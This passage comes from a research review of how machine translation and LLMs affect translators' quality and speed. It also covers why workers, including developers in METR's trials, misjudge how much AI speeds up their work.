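| Van Tellingen and colleagues | 8 professionals | Plain post-editing | No significant difference | 6 of 8 felt faster |
| Coppers and colleagues | 26 professionals | Same suggestions, unexplained | 2% more (not significant) | Mostly neutral |
| Lee and colleagues | 9 German majors | Plain post-editing, with formatting by hand | 19% less | All found suggestions useful |
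| Briva-Iglesias | 11 professionals | Plain post-editing | 14% less | Better experience |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 professionals | LLM in a chat window | 34% less | Lower workload |

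## What editing a machine draft does to quality

On ordinary texts, machine drafts edited by a translator are usually as good as translations done without machine help. Whether editing still improves on the raw machine output is less certain, and the answer changes as the drafts get better.

### Edited drafts and unaided translations

In most experiments, edited drafts have scored as well as unaided translations or slightly better. Green and colleagues' translators produced better work in all three languages when they edited Google Translate drafts in 2013. At the Swiss bank, Läubli and colleagues found equal or slightly better quality with neural drafts. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) reports that earlier research also found equal or slightly better quality. Merali's translators scored about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when they used LLMs.

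The grading should be blind because readers' preferences can depend on whether they think a translation is human. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave readers human and machine translations of the same books. Of 30 readers, 17 correctly guessed which was which, about what chance would give, but readers tended to prefer the version they believed was human.

### How a draft steers its editor

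Edited machine drafts and unaided translations can get equal quality scores and still differ consistently in how they are written. Translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit than texts originally written in the same language, and they keep traces of the source language. Scholars call this translationese. Toral compared edited and unaided translations by computer and found the edited ones simpler, more conventional and closer to the source. Toral calls this stronger form of translationese *post-editese*.

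Editing a machine draft can produce a text that reads more like its source even when nobody makes a mistake. In the Leiden experiment, an editor could reasonably keep the draft's *ontdekken* ("discover"), while a translator starting from the English sentence would more likely have thought of *erachter komen* ("find out"). A grader would mark neither as an error, but the effect builds up over hundreds of such decisions.

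Toral's drafts came from systems older than LLMs. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared how literal translations from English into 54 languages were when produced by humans, two neural systems and six LLMs. It used an index of six measures, such as how closely a translation keeps the grammatical pattern of the source. The human translations were less literal than those of every system, but recent LLMs came considerably closer to the human level. Translations edited from LLM drafts should therefore follow the source less closely than those edited from older drafts, but this is an inference, because nobody in the study edited the machine translations. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) still lists post-editese among the persistent concerns about editing.

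In literary translation, editing a machine draft has lowered quality enough for reviewers to notice. Slator's *Creativity in machine translation research* describes a 2022 experiment with four professional literary translators that compared unaided translations, edited neural machine drafts and raw machine output. The experiment measured creativity by combining the number of inventive solutions to problems in the source text with the number and severity of errors. Unaided translations scored highest, followed by edited drafts and then raw output. The reviewers unanimously called the unaided translation extremely good and the edited draft "neither good nor bad". The translators said that the machine draft had "primed or conditioned" them.

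Castaldo and colleagues found no such loss with LLM drafts in 2025. Their translators of *Oryx and Crake* reached a similar level of creativity with and without a draft. Better drafts may explain this. Another possible explanation is that these translators changed more than half the words even in the GPT drafts, so they may have kept less of the machine's wording than an ordinary post-editor would. With four translators and one novel, the study is too small to separate the two explanations or rule out a modest loss.

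Larger experiments on creativity would be expensive because software can't yet replace the human graders. Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) asked experienced literary translators to annotate human, machine and edited translations in three genres and three language pairs. Results from automatic metrics and LLM judges matched the professionals' assessments of creativity poorly.

Drafts can also lead translators into plain errors. *Quantifying the Influence of MT Output in the Translators' Performance* (Zampieri and Vela, 2014) describes an experiment that Lynne Bowker published in 2005. One group worked without a translation memory, another had a normal one, and a third had one in which Bowker had planted errors. Under time pressure, those using a translation memory were not critical enough of its suggestions. In another experiment the paper describes, from 2009, eight translators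 made more errors with fuzzy matches of 80–90% than with machine drafts or when working unaided. A fuzzy match reads well because a person wrote it, which may make its errors easy to miss.

Bowker's result concerns translation memories, although warnings about AI often rely on it. None of the LLM experiments above repeated it under time pressure. The closest evidence is from Leiden, where professionals who edited LLM drafts without highlights missed more than a third of the planted errors, although they had no tight deadline.

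### Errors fixed and errors introduced

An editor removes some of the machine's errors and sometimes adds new ones. The net gain is the number of errors fixed minus the number introduced. If a draft has *N* errors, and the editor fixes a share *p* of them and introduces *m* new ones, the finished text has

(1 − *p*)*N* + *m*

errors. Editing improves the text only if *N* is greater than *m*/*p*.

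Suppose an editor fixes 60% of the errors in a draft and adds one. A draft with ten errors would end up with five, but a draft with one error would end up with 1.4 on average. Editing would therefore improve a draft, on average, only if it started with more than about 1.7 errors.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, measured these quantities. They used three commercial neural systems (DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation) to translate scientific abstracts from English into French. The abstracts came from natural language processing, the field that builds such systems. Two groups edited the drafts. One had four people, whom Minder and colleagues call translators, though the group also drew on linguists, teachers and students of translation. The other had 16 natural language processing researchers. Minder and colleagues then annotated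 the 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

| | Translators | Researchers in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 358 | 353 |
| Fixed | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
| Missed or badly corrected | 164 | 98 |
| New errors introduced | 26 | 33 |
| Errors in the edited texts | 190 | 131 |

The translators fixed a little over half of the errors and introduced about one per abstract, close to the invented example. At those rates, editing an abstract of about 150 words breaks even when the draft has two errors. These drafts had about 15, so editing clearly improved them. If a much better machine left only one or two errors per abstract, the same editing habits would bring no improvement.

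Those habits might change with the quality of the draft. An editor who finds nothing wrong may leave the text alone and so introduce no errors. But the errors that a strong system leaves are probably harder to spot, which would lower *p*. Editors also change things that were already right. The researchers made 99 changes that replaced one correct wording with another, and the translators made 49. Each such change takes time and risks adding a new error without removing an old one.

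Severity also matters, because a major error carries five times the penalty of a minor one. If a draft has one major error, and the editor has a 60% chance of fixing it but adds one minor error, the expected penalty falls from 5 points to 3, even though the expected number of errors rises. Paying an editor to check a nearly perfect draft can therefore be worthwhile if the remaining error is serious enough.

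Minder and colleagues also scored the texts by the severity of their errors, on a scale where 100 is a perfect translation. The drafts averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the researchers' versions 87.2. COMET, an automatic metric from the same family as xCOMET, rose by less than one point for either group, so a company that relied on it would have concluded that the editors contributed almost nothing.

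The gap between the researchers and the translators is less certain than the gap between raw and edited texts. The researchers were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers, and authors know what their own sentences should say. All the critical errors in the edited texts came from one text edited by one translator. The annotators could also see which group had edited each text. Still, a gain of 16 points or more is too large for these problems to explain, and a lack of subject knowledge is a plausible reason why the translators left nearly twice as many errors untouched as the researchers did (131 against 68).

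### Beating the better of the two

The arithmetic suggests that people add most where the machine is weak. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests this idea across many kinds of work by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combined results are in Hedges' *g*, an effect size in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

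In the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), enough to lift an average unaided person above about 74% of the unaided group. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the terms used for translation, the experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair fell well short of it (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good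 at judging when to overrule the machine, while people who are worse than the machine overrule it at the wrong moments.

Few of these experiments resemble editing a translation. Only 34 of the 370 results (9%) came from tasks with an open-ended product, such as a text or an image. In the rest, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. On the open-ended tasks, a person and an AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but the confidence interval, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. The paper describes one experiment that closely matches post-editing, in which people edited summaries written by an AI. On a seven-point scale, the AI's summaries scored 4.7, the edited ones 5.5 and those that people wrote unaided 5.8. Editing improved the drafts but did not bring them up to the level of unaided writing, much as in the literary experiment of 2022.

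Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few researchers measure the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. The analysis combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, and it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models.

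Both analyses mainly measure average performance, but an employer may care more about rare, very serious errors. The 2024 paper makes this point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping a person in the process to catch a few such errors even if the average score falls. In translation, it may likewise be worth keeping a person to catch an error such as a reversed negation in a medical abstract.

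In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In one experiment from the earlier analysis, an AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed the rest to a human. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The equivalent in translation would be to send post-editors only the doubtful sentences instead of having them check every one, which would also save time. But that requires quality estimation good enough to find the doubtful sentences, and the software in the Leiden experiment missed about a third of the planted errors.

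### Overlapping mistakes

The quality of the edited translation depends on whether the translator and the machine get the same sentences wrong, as well as on their relative strength. Suppose each, working alone, would get 10 sentences in 100 wrong. If they fail on the same 10, combining their work can't fix them, but if they fail on different ones, a person who always recognised the better version would finish with no errors.

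Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out what this means for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. In their model, the person and the AI each have a noisy estimate of the truth. The person wants a rule for using the AI's estimate that can never leave them worse off than ignoring it, whatever the AI's true quality within a plausible range. Such a rule exists only if

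γ < δ*h*

The symbol γ is the largest possible covariance (how far two quantities move together) between the person's errors and the AI's. The symbol δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and *h* is the share of the variation in the person's own judgements that comes from error.

If δ = 0.5, a poor judge with *h* = 0.6 can safely use the AI as long as the overlap between their errors stays below 0.3. For a good judge with *h* = 0.2, the limit is 0.1, so a better judge needs an AI whose errors resemble theirs less. The condition always holds if the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. Overlap matters much less if the person knows exactly how good the AI is, because any new information the AI provides can then help.

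Byun and Wilder call a human-AI pair complementary when it beats the person alone, a lower standard than beating both the person and the AI. Even this can be hard to achieve. They found that people and LLMs tended to err in the same direction when forecasting and when predicting the results of social-science research. Telling the LLM to look for factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it.

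That study did not involve translation, but post-editing probably increases the overlap between human and machine errors. An editor who reads the draft before translating the sentence independently is more likely to accept the machine's reading of an ambiguous phrase, as the translators who felt "primed" reported. Translating each sentence first and then comparing it with the draft would keep the editor's errors independent of the machine's, but it would also take up all the time the draft saves.

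### An LLM as the editor

Some companies now have an LLM do the editing. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) tested such a system at Welocalize, a translation company that employs them both and sells the product. The LLM receives the source text, a draft, style rules, and similar sentences that people have already translated and reviewed. The full dataset contained 71,262 segments of client text, translated from English into ten languages. Sixty professional translators judged a sample of 6,618 source segments. They saw the systems' versions in random order and didn't know which system had produced each one.

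Google Translate's output contained 23% fewer errors, and 32% fewer major or critical ones, after the LLM edited it. Graders ranked the edited version first 57% of the time and the unedited version first 44% of the time, with ties allowed. When the same LLM translated directly from the source, with the same style rules and examples, its output was no better than Google's. So the draft was useful to the LLM too, though direct translation cost only about 40 cents per 600 segments, compared with a dollar for Google.

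Like human editors, the LLM handled fuzzy matches poorly. In a version of the system that started partly from translation memory, fuzzy matches made up 19% of the segments but contained 33% of the severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni think the LLM may preserve or even amplify faults in its input. In the blind ranking, the version that used translation memory did worse than the one that started from Google Translate alone, even though more than a third of its segments were exact matches that the LLM left untouched.

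The automatic scores favored the product more than the graders did. The LLM-edited versions differed from the finished human translation by only 11–12% in edit distance, against 21% for Google Translate. But the finished versions were post-edited texts. If those editors had started from the LLM's output, their versions would resemble it for that reason alone. The blind grading avoids this problem, but the product still had an advantage because Google Translate had no access to the clients' terminology.

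An LLM can also edit a human draft. Marmonier and colleagues gave their six LLMs first drafts by human translators in the 54 languages. They compared the results with human editors' versions of the same drafts, using an automatic error measure from 0 (best) to 25. The human drafts scored 3.0. The strongest LLM, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, improved them to between 2.8 and 2.9. Gemma's own translations from scratch scored 3.3 at best, so the human draft and the LLM editor together did better than either alone. The other five LLMs made the drafts worse, and one nearly doubled the error score.

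The comparison is biased against the LLMs in one way, because the reference texts are edited copies of the human drafts. The human editors left 57% of the segments unchanged, so any change an LLM made to those segments took its version further from the reference. But Ferstler and colleagues found that automatic metrics favour machine output more than readers do. Even so, the contrast between the strong model and the weak ones is what the net-gain formula predicts when editors of different skill work on a good draft.

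The LLMs also rewrote idiomatic passages and left literal ones alone, whereas human editors tended to rework the literal ones. An LLM editor may therefore fix terminology and grammar but do little to reduce post-editese.

### What professionals still add to LLM drafts

LLMs have given editors better drafts to start from. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* cites several studies that report sentence-level LLM translation close to or above human quality. If that held everywhere, we would expect from the 2024 meta-analysis that professionals would make such drafts worse.

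In Leiden, editing raised the average score from 66–71 to 84–87. Some of that gain may come from repairing the planted errors, and a current model would leave less to repair than xTower did. In literary texts, Castaldo and colleagues found only a minimal difference in creativity between the raw LLM drafts and the edited versions, even though the translators had rewritten much of the wording.

How much is left to fix depends on the text. The table gives the average number of major and critical errors per segment in Nunziatini and Speroni's blind grading.

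| Type of text | Google Translate | LLM translating directly | Google Translate edited by LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Support | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Product/service | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Medical devices | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Segments in the full dataset average about eight words. At that length, and if the table's figures are averages across graders, the best system left roughly 8 serious errors per 1,000 words of marketing text and 28 per 1,000 words of text about medical devices. A human editor who caught 62.5% of them, the rate for plain post-editing in Leiden, would remove about 5 from the marketing text and 18 from the medical text, not counting any new errors the editor introduced. This is a rough estimate, since planted errors may be easier to catch. Specialist linguists graded the medical texts and other translators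 graded the rest, so stricter grading may explain part of the gap between the two.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret because a different group of six people graded the translations in each language. The order of the systems was broadly the same in all ten languages, with the LLM-edited Google drafts best and DeepL last. Spanish translations had many errors but relatively few serious ones, while Korean translations had few errors, a high share of which were serious. An editor of Korean drafts may therefore make fewer changes than an editor of Spanish drafts and still prevent more harm.

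Automatic scores are a poor guide to which languages need an editor. In *DivEMT*, the Vietnamese drafts scored high and the Dutch ones low, yet translators edited the Vietnamese drafts more heavily.

In literary translation, much of the work left for an editor may be catching lapses. *Workflow matters* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared professional translations with the output of two systems in which several LLM agents divided the work. Expert graders found both systems about as accurate as the professionals. The system built around the strengths of LLMs had the better style, but it sometimes added material that was not in the original. The other system followed the human sequence of drafting and revising, and its translations were concise but sometimes lacked flow. Ferstler and colleagues found that machine quality varied more within a single book than human quality did. An editor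 who reads the whole book against the original can remove added material and repair weak chapters, even if most pages need no change.

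## Why perceived and measured gains differ

Workers often overestimate or underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In Leiden, six of eight translators thought ready-made corrections had made them faster, although their average speed had not changed. Other translators have believed that machine drafts slowed them down when the drafts saved them a little time. Surveys cost far less than timed experiments, so it helps employers and researchers to know which of these estimates they can trust.

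### What translators notice

*Perception vs Reality* (Gaspari, Toral and colleagues, 2014) compared timings with opinions at two media organisations, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision. Twenty staff, including journalists and editors, translated entries for their organisations' public wikis, partly from scratch and partly by post-editing, which meant correcting drafts from a statistical machine translation system. All had translated before, but none had trained in post-editing. For each language direction, five people then rated which method was faster, from 1 (post-editing) to 5 (translating from scratch), and which they preferred, from 1 (post-editing) to 3 (translating from scratch).

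| Direction | Measured change in output per hour with post-editing | Which felt faster (1–5) | Which they preferred (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | +13.6% | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| English to German | +3.5% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| English to Dutch | −7.9% | 4.75 | 2.8 |
| German to English | −19.2% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The staff who translated from Dutch into English correctly thought post-editing was slightly faster, although Gaspari and colleagues write in summary that users perceived it as slower for all the language pairs. Staff were also right that it was slower from English into Dutch and from German into English. Their only clear mistake was from English into German, where the true gain was too small to notice without timing.

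The translators were worse at judging the size of the effect. Those who translated into Dutch were the most convinced that post-editing was slower, yet they lost only 8% of their output. Those who translated from German lost more than twice as much but were less sure that post-editing was slower. Preferences were even less related to measured speed. Four of the five people who gained 13.6% would still have preferred to translate from scratch, while the group that lost the most was evenly split.

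Gaspari and colleagues also convert the timings to the five-point scale and conclude that judgements of speed were biased towards translating from scratch by about 0.8 points. On that scale, a 5 means that post-editing takes twice as long. But someone who was certain that it took slightly longer could also reasonably have chosen 5, so the 0.8 figure probably exaggerates the bias.

For *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation*, Teixeira interviewed ten professional translators at a small company in Barcelona straight after they had worked in two ways. Each translated two excerpts of a little over 500 words from an IBM software guide into Spanish. Both came with the same mix of suggestions, a quarter from machine translation and the rest from a translation memory. For one text, the program labelled the source of each suggestion and marked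 the differences in fuzzy matches, as these translators were used to. For the other, it inserted the suggestions without labels.

Seven of the ten translators thought they had been faster with the labels. Teixeira counts five of those seven as right, but one of the five took exactly 139 seconds per 100 words in both settings. Two translators thought they had been faster without labels. One of them was, and the other was 5% slower without them. The last translator noticed no difference but had taken 37% longer without labels. So only five of the ten identified the faster setting, as many as we would expect from guessing. They did better when the difference was large. Three of the four whose times differed by about 30% or more were right.

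Translators may judge how machine translation affects their speed more accurately from long experience than from a single session. Before their experiment comparing machine drafts with fuzzy matches, Sánchez-Gijón and colleagues asked the eight translators whether machine translation slowed them down. The three who said it did averaged 29.3 seconds per machine suggestion, a figure raised by a few very slow sentences, while the three who said it did not averaged 17.8 seconds. Those who said it slowed them down took only 12.8 seconds per fuzzy match, so machine translation was slower for them than the help they were used to. The suggestions carried no labels, so they can't have slowed down just because they disliked the source.

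This result is encouraging, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the slowest sentence alone accounts for about half of the gap between the two groups. On a typical machine suggestion, the sceptics were quicker than the other group, whose median was 5.4 seconds. The sceptics may have formed their opinion from the few sentences that went badly. Sánchez-Gijón and colleagues think the unpredictability of machine suggestions helps explain why translators are reluctant to use machine translation.

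### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known case of misjudgement comes from software. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in a large project they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use AI, and they logged how long they worked. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

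The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning a 38% cut.

These developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, even though they estimated and recorded task times fairly well. The correlation between the predicted and actual length of a task was 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their logs were also accurate. On the tasks for which METR had usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the developers' logs and 25% according to the recordings.

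Over-optimism about AI may itself have made the developers slower. They didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the trial's slowdown result no longer describes AI coding tools. The gap between people's estimates and the measurements may remain, because it comes from how people judge their own speed.

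### Missing tasks and missing people

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated time saving with AI was 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the data alone do not establish that AI saved either group time.

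METR thinks these figures understate the gain, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were often missing from the study. Developers chose which tasks to submit, and each submitted task had an even chance of being assigned to "no AI". Submitting a task that AI would make much quicker therefore meant risking having to do it by hand. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

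The choice of which tasks to include in a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, and a coin flip decides whether each is done with AI, the trial will correctly show a saving of 10%, but only for those eight tasks.

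Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks in this way. Others refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money, although the researchers think that rising expectations of AI mattered more.

Developers were also less likely to finish a task after it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest unaided tasks, the remaining ones are easier than average, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Logging time had also become harder, because many developers now work on another task while an AI agent runs. Counting the whole wait overstates the time the agent's task took, and leaving it out can hide the time spent monitoring the agent.

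The size of this bias is unknown. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which would limit the bias. TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a time saving of about 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest measured gains, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This assumption deliberately favours a large gain, so 20% is a rough indication of how large the gain could be once selection is accounted for.

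The 2025 trial probably had the same selection problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk being assigned "no AI" on tasks that felt important or daunting. So the effect of early-2025 tools on all of these developers' work may have been better than a 19% slowdown. But selection can't explain why the developers misjudged the effect, because they made their 24% forecast about the same tasks that were then randomly assigned.

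### Faster work and more valuable work

The developer in the invented example might never have done the two 20-hour tasks without AI. If so, counting the 36 hours saved on them as a gain would be misleading, because nobody would have spent those hours.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) works through a simpler case. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four changes to a program, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a program change but doesn't speed up the documents. The original work now takes six hours, so output per hour rises by 8 ÷ 6, or 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now produces four documents and eight changes. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, which suggests a gain of 12 ÷ 8, or 50%.

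The gain in value lies between the gain measured on the old work and the gain measured on the new work, because the engineer chose to make the extra changes but had not thought them worth an hour each before. METR illustrates this by setting the value of a day's work at the square root of documents times changes. Value then rises from 4 to 5.7, or 41%. The three figures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a program change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% measured on the old work, 124% in value and 200% measured on the new work.

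*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the general version of this ordering, for a person who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce the most value. METR calls a job that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task", and translation has them too. A chatbot may put paragraphs into French five times faster than someone could by hand, but that doesn't mean AI speeds up all the translation they used to do by a factor of five, because they would never have translated some of those paragraphs without it.

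A person who compares the time this month's work took with the time it would have taken by hand is measuring speed on the new tasks, which gives the highest of the three figures. To test whether this happens, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. It asked them how much AI had changed their speed and, in three differently worded questions, the value of their work. The median answers were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value.

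METR gives an example of how a respondent could report such a large gain in speed. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week now contains 36 hours of ordinary work plus a website that would have taken 120 hours, so the academic has done 156 hours of work in 40 and is 3.9 times as fast. If the website is worth only as much as four hours of ordinary work, the value of the week hasn't changed. The researchers had expected such cases to make the difference between the answers about speed and value even larger.

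The value figures are probably too high as well. METR examined seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. It could check the public work of only two, and both had overstated their gains. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, a period in which METR's own trial measured a slowdown, though in a different group of people. The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the other respondents came largely from its own networks and social media. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

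Estimates from software have the same weakness. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with a coding agent. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken a skilled engineer without AI. Dividing this by the time staff spent gave savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher regards the result as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. Epoch AI, a research group that made similar estimates, explains that engineers without AI would build less or build differently, instead of reproducing the same output by hand.

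Counting output doesn't avoid the problem either. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for a researcher's whole output. In the simplest version, output rises by

*M*^β

where *M* is the rise in the amount of code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was half, and AI didn't help with anything else, eight times the code means √8, or 2.8 times the output. But AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers produced about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by this leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and a gain of about 2.1 times.

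Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with its assumptions. One is that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. People who overrate AI, or who enjoy using it, will write more code than is worthwhile, and the formula will count the extra code as a gain. Workers' mistakes can therefore affect the estimate even though it isn't based on their opinions.

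### Testing the explanations

Doing different tasks can account for some of the inflated answers in the survey, but not for the errors in the 2025 trial, where the developers set their tasks in advance. They may have done a little more on each task. With AI they wrote 47% more code per predicted hour, though this difference was not statistically significant, and the developers who said their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others. In the translation experiments the researchers chose the texts, so other explanations must account for the errors there.

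The clearest direct evidence is for the effect of attitudes towards the tool. Two of Teixeira's translators believed that the text without labels contained more machine translation than the other text, although Teixeira had told them that both had the same mix. This belief led one of them to think that the unlabelled text was slower to translate ("mostly machine, so it takes me longer"), but that translator took 139 seconds per 100 words in both settings.

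The METR trial is consistent with this. Economists and machine-learning experts who had not worked on the tasks expected even larger time savings than the developers did, so a general belief about AI was enough to make people optimistic. After dozens of hours of work, the developers lowered their own estimate only from 24% to 20%. Attitudes could also explain why translators in 2014 underestimated the gains and developers in 2025 overestimated them, since many translators disliked machine translation and many developers were enthusiastic about AI. But this compares only two professions, a decade apart, and they also differed in other ways.

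METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, their answers because they knew about the 2025 result. Either way, the difference suggests that what people have read about AI influences what they report about themselves.

The developers also did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Their predictions explained only 35–41% of the variation in how long tasks took. Each developer did about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference would have been almost impossible to notice. Working both ways on the same day doesn't solve the problem, because the texts differ. Teixeira's translators did this and were still right only half the time.

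The evidence for this explanation is strong but indirect, since no experiment gave some workers the missing comparison and checked whether their estimates improved. The explanation is also incomplete. If people only lacked a comparison, their estimates should be too high about as often as too low. Instead, the errors tend to go in one direction, because people without a comparison rely on what they already believe.

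People might also forget the time they spend checking the machine's output or waiting for it. METR's screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Their tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI. If they had forgotten all of the checking and waiting, the remaining 87% of that time would still have made them feel about 4% slower. To feel 20% faster, they would have had to forget a third of their working time. They may also have forgotten some of the time they spent writing prompts or sitting idle, but forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause, because the logs they filled in task by task included the checking and waiting and were accurate.

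There is also no good evidence that work feels faster because it is easier. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because it made the work more pleasant or because they still believed it made them faster. Translators seem able to tell effort and speed apart. The staff who translated from Dutch into English thought post-editing was slightly faster but took slightly more effort, and some of Teixeira's translators felt more comfortable with the labels but thought they might be faster without them. A proper test would record both effort and estimated time after each task, and none of these studies did.

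### What a sound measurement needs

The trials suggest that workers can log their own time and predict roughly how long a task should take, but researchers have to measure the effect of AI by comparing the logged times of randomly assigned tasks. The developers' logs agreed with the screen recordings. In the 2025 trial, the tasks that allowed AI took 34% longer on average, but the developers' predictions of unaided time showed that the random assignment had, by chance, put slightly harder tasks in this group. Adjusting for those predictions reduced the slowdown to 19%.

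Researchers also need to prevent participants from choosing tasks according to what they expect from AI. The simplest way is to give everyone the same tasks, as most translation experiments do. A translator who has agreed to edit eight set texts can't hold back the one that would be tedious by hand. However, a set text or program may be unlike the work people normally do. METR is considering this design, along with shorter and better-paid trials that fewer people would refuse or abandon. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and researchers would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

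A trial should report how many people declined to take part, how many tasks participants withheld, and how many they left unfinished in each condition. Where possible, it should also record the tasks people say they would have submitted if they could have kept AI. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a small measured gain means that AI helps little or that the people it helps most didn't take part.

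Quality and value need separate measurements. Some developers in the follow-up told METR that the quality of their finished work on a given task, such as the code itself or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. Blind grading, as in the translation experiments, can measure such differences for a fixed text, but it can't show whether an extra task was worth doing. For that, METR recommends asking managers, who may have less reason than the workers themselves to overrate the benefit, and asking about value instead of speed.

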